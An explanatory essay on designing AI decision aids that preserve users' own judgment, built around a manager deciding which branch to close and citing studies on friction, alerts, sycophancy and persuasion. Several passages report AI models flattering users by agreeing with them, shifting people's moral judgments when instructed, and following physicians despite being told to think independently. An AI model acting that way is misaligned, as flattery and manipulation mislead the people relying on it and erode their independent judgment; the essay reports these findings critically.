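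Deliberate friction means making it slightly harder to accept advice without thinking. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists some methods researchers have studied, such as delaying the AI's recommendation, showing its confidence level, or making people answer first. A delay does little harm when the decision is whether to close a branch, but it would annoy someone ordering printer paper, and people soon click through a warning they see every day.

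Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to add friction by stopping when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to need a person. Agents tend to carry out any request that breaks no fixed rule. With this change, an agent told to "clear the queue" would process the refunds and ask the manager about Branch 7. This interrupts the manager far less often than having them approve everything, but it depends on the agent recognising which decision is important.

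Rewards and quick feedback also made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's third study. A company can offer both for sales forecasts, but it can't tell a manager right away whether she closed the right branch.

### Alerts without answers

A tool can also point out a problem and leave the solution to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with giving the solution in a study of about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles (*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, INSEAD Knowledge). In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

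Players did better with either kind of AI help, a recommended move or an alert, than with none. When the AI told them what to play, they chose better moves at the critical moment, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. One player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Players who received only an alert improved less at the critical moment but played better afterwards.

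Laziness may not be the whole explanation. A very strong move can lead to a position the player doesn't understand, because the plan behind the move was never theirs. The manager could have the same problem. If the tool recommends closing Branch 7 and keeping its delivery depot, she may not know what to do when the landlord refuses to split the lease. If it only warns her that the branch's rent is about to overtake its profit, she has to make her own plan and is more likely to know which parts she can give up.

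Alerts worked best for people who already knew how to act on them. Expert players got over 70 per cent of the benefit of being told the move from an alert alone, while weaker players gained less and often needed to be told the move. Alerts also direct people's attention, which gives the tool some control over what they examine. A manager who investigates only the branches the tool flags may never look at Branch 4.

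### Verdicts, reasons and questions

When a manager asks an AI assistant "Which branch should I close?", the assistant can name a branch, explain why, or ask what the manager cares about. According to *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), language models usually fill in what a question leaves out and commit to an answer rather than ask for clarification. For Branch 7, the question may leave out how much weight the manager gives to long service compared with rent.

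Adding reasons may only make the assistant more persuasive, as some of the experiments on explanations suggested. Sources may help more. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that sources helped people reject wrong answers, although both sources and explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. A link to the clause in the lease is probably more useful to the manager than a paragraph on why the lease matters, as long as she opens it.

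Asking a person what she values before making a recommendation has the clearest effect on ownership, because the tool can then base the recommendation on her standard. A question like "Would you accept a lower saving to avoid redundancies?" takes her a minute to answer, but if the tool asks twenty of them, she will start answering without thinking. The choice of questions can also steer her as much as a shortlist can. Questions that make people reason about an answer they have already received serve a different purpose, so evidence for them doesn't show that asking about values works.

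None of this helps if the assistant tells her what she wants to hear. Agreement from a tool that always repeats her view gives her no evidence that she is right. Flattery can also affect more than the decision. *LLMs as Oracles* cites research in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They may have felt more certain of their own judgment while the model's agreement gave them less reason to think the conflict through.

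An assistant that argues with everything can't solve the problem, since automatic objections are as uninformative as automatic agreement. Forceful disagreement can also make people abandon a view without giving them a better one. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites a study in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. It also cites evidence that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later decided alone.

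Some of these people may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, in which case the AI didn't displace their judgment. Opinionated assistants also don't always change minds. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbots that left donations unchanged gave more facts than the human advisers did, and stated and justified their opinions more often. People corrected by an AI may still not learn to do without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe false claims less but left them with no lasting skill at judging new ones.

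In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" and tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and should not flatter them or always agree. Under both documents, a model can give the manager a plain recommendation, but it shouldn't praise her plan to close Branch 7 just because she sounds attached to it.

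Published rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was explicitly told to think independently but still appeared to follow the physicians. It was a version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Anthropic's more recent study of Claude conversations measured actual use, and found that users often liked potentially disempowering replies, which suggests that companies can't rely on ratings to enforce these rules. A more direct test would give a model the same twelve sets of accounts many times, changing only which branch the user says she favours, and count how often the model recommends that branch.

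### When a clear recommendation is better

Some people will find this approach patronising. A manager who asks which branch to close may reasonably object to getting a list of questions about her values, because she may have thought about them for years and want a second opinion on the numbers. If the tool could recommend a branch but withholds the recommendation for the good of her character, she also loses evidence she could use.

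Holding back can also harm other people. The physicians who saw the AI's answer from the start made better decisions about what to do next, and patients are unlikely to value a doctor's independence if it leads to a worse diagnosis. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs to be told what to do rather than asked to reflect. The weaker chess players also needed answers more than alerts, so an assistant that gives everyone only alerts would do the least for the people who most need help.

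These are good arguments against hiding recommendations, but not against letting people choose when to see them. The manager can ask for the facts on Monday and the recommendation on Wednesday. If the recommendation comes with the assumption that most affects it, for example that all the staff at Branch 7 can transfer, she has a clear answer and a way to dispute it. The case for giving a recommendation is also weaker on questions of value, where the tool has no track record.

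### Closing Branch 7, step by step

The manager begins without the tool's recommendation. She reads the accounts for all twelve branches, or at least the ones she thinks are weakest, and writes down her choice, her reasons and what would change her mind. She also decides roughly how much saving she would give up to avoid redundancies. This step has the most evidence behind it, although the evidence shows it makes people more independent, not more accurate.

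She then gives the tool her standards but not her choice, and asks it to assess all twelve branches, cite the documents it used and give a reason for every branch it rules out. Keeping her choice out of the prompt takes no extra effort, and it is the best way to make any agreement between the tool's assessment and her choice meaningful.

Suppose the tool recommends closing Branch 9 when she had chosen Branch 7. She asks it for the case against closing each branch and reads the leases. If she missed a penalty clause in Branch 7's lease that would cost more than closing the branch saves, she has a reason to switch that she could explain to anyone. If the recommendation depends on an assumption that rent matters more than jobs, she corrects the assumption and runs the comparison again. If she finds no reason to switch except that the recommendation sounds confident, she asks the person who runs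 Branch 9 and treats the recommendation as she would one from a consultant whose record she doesn't know.

Whichever branch she chooses, she records her first view, the tool's recommendation and what decided it. The company has told her that she won't have to defend disagreeing with the tool any more than agreeing with it. The tool may draft the lease notice and the announcement, but it can't send either. If the drafts are ready at ten to five, she leaves them until the morning, then checks the announcement for promises nobody has made.

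The following quarter, she assesses two of the remaining branches before anyone runs the tool on them.
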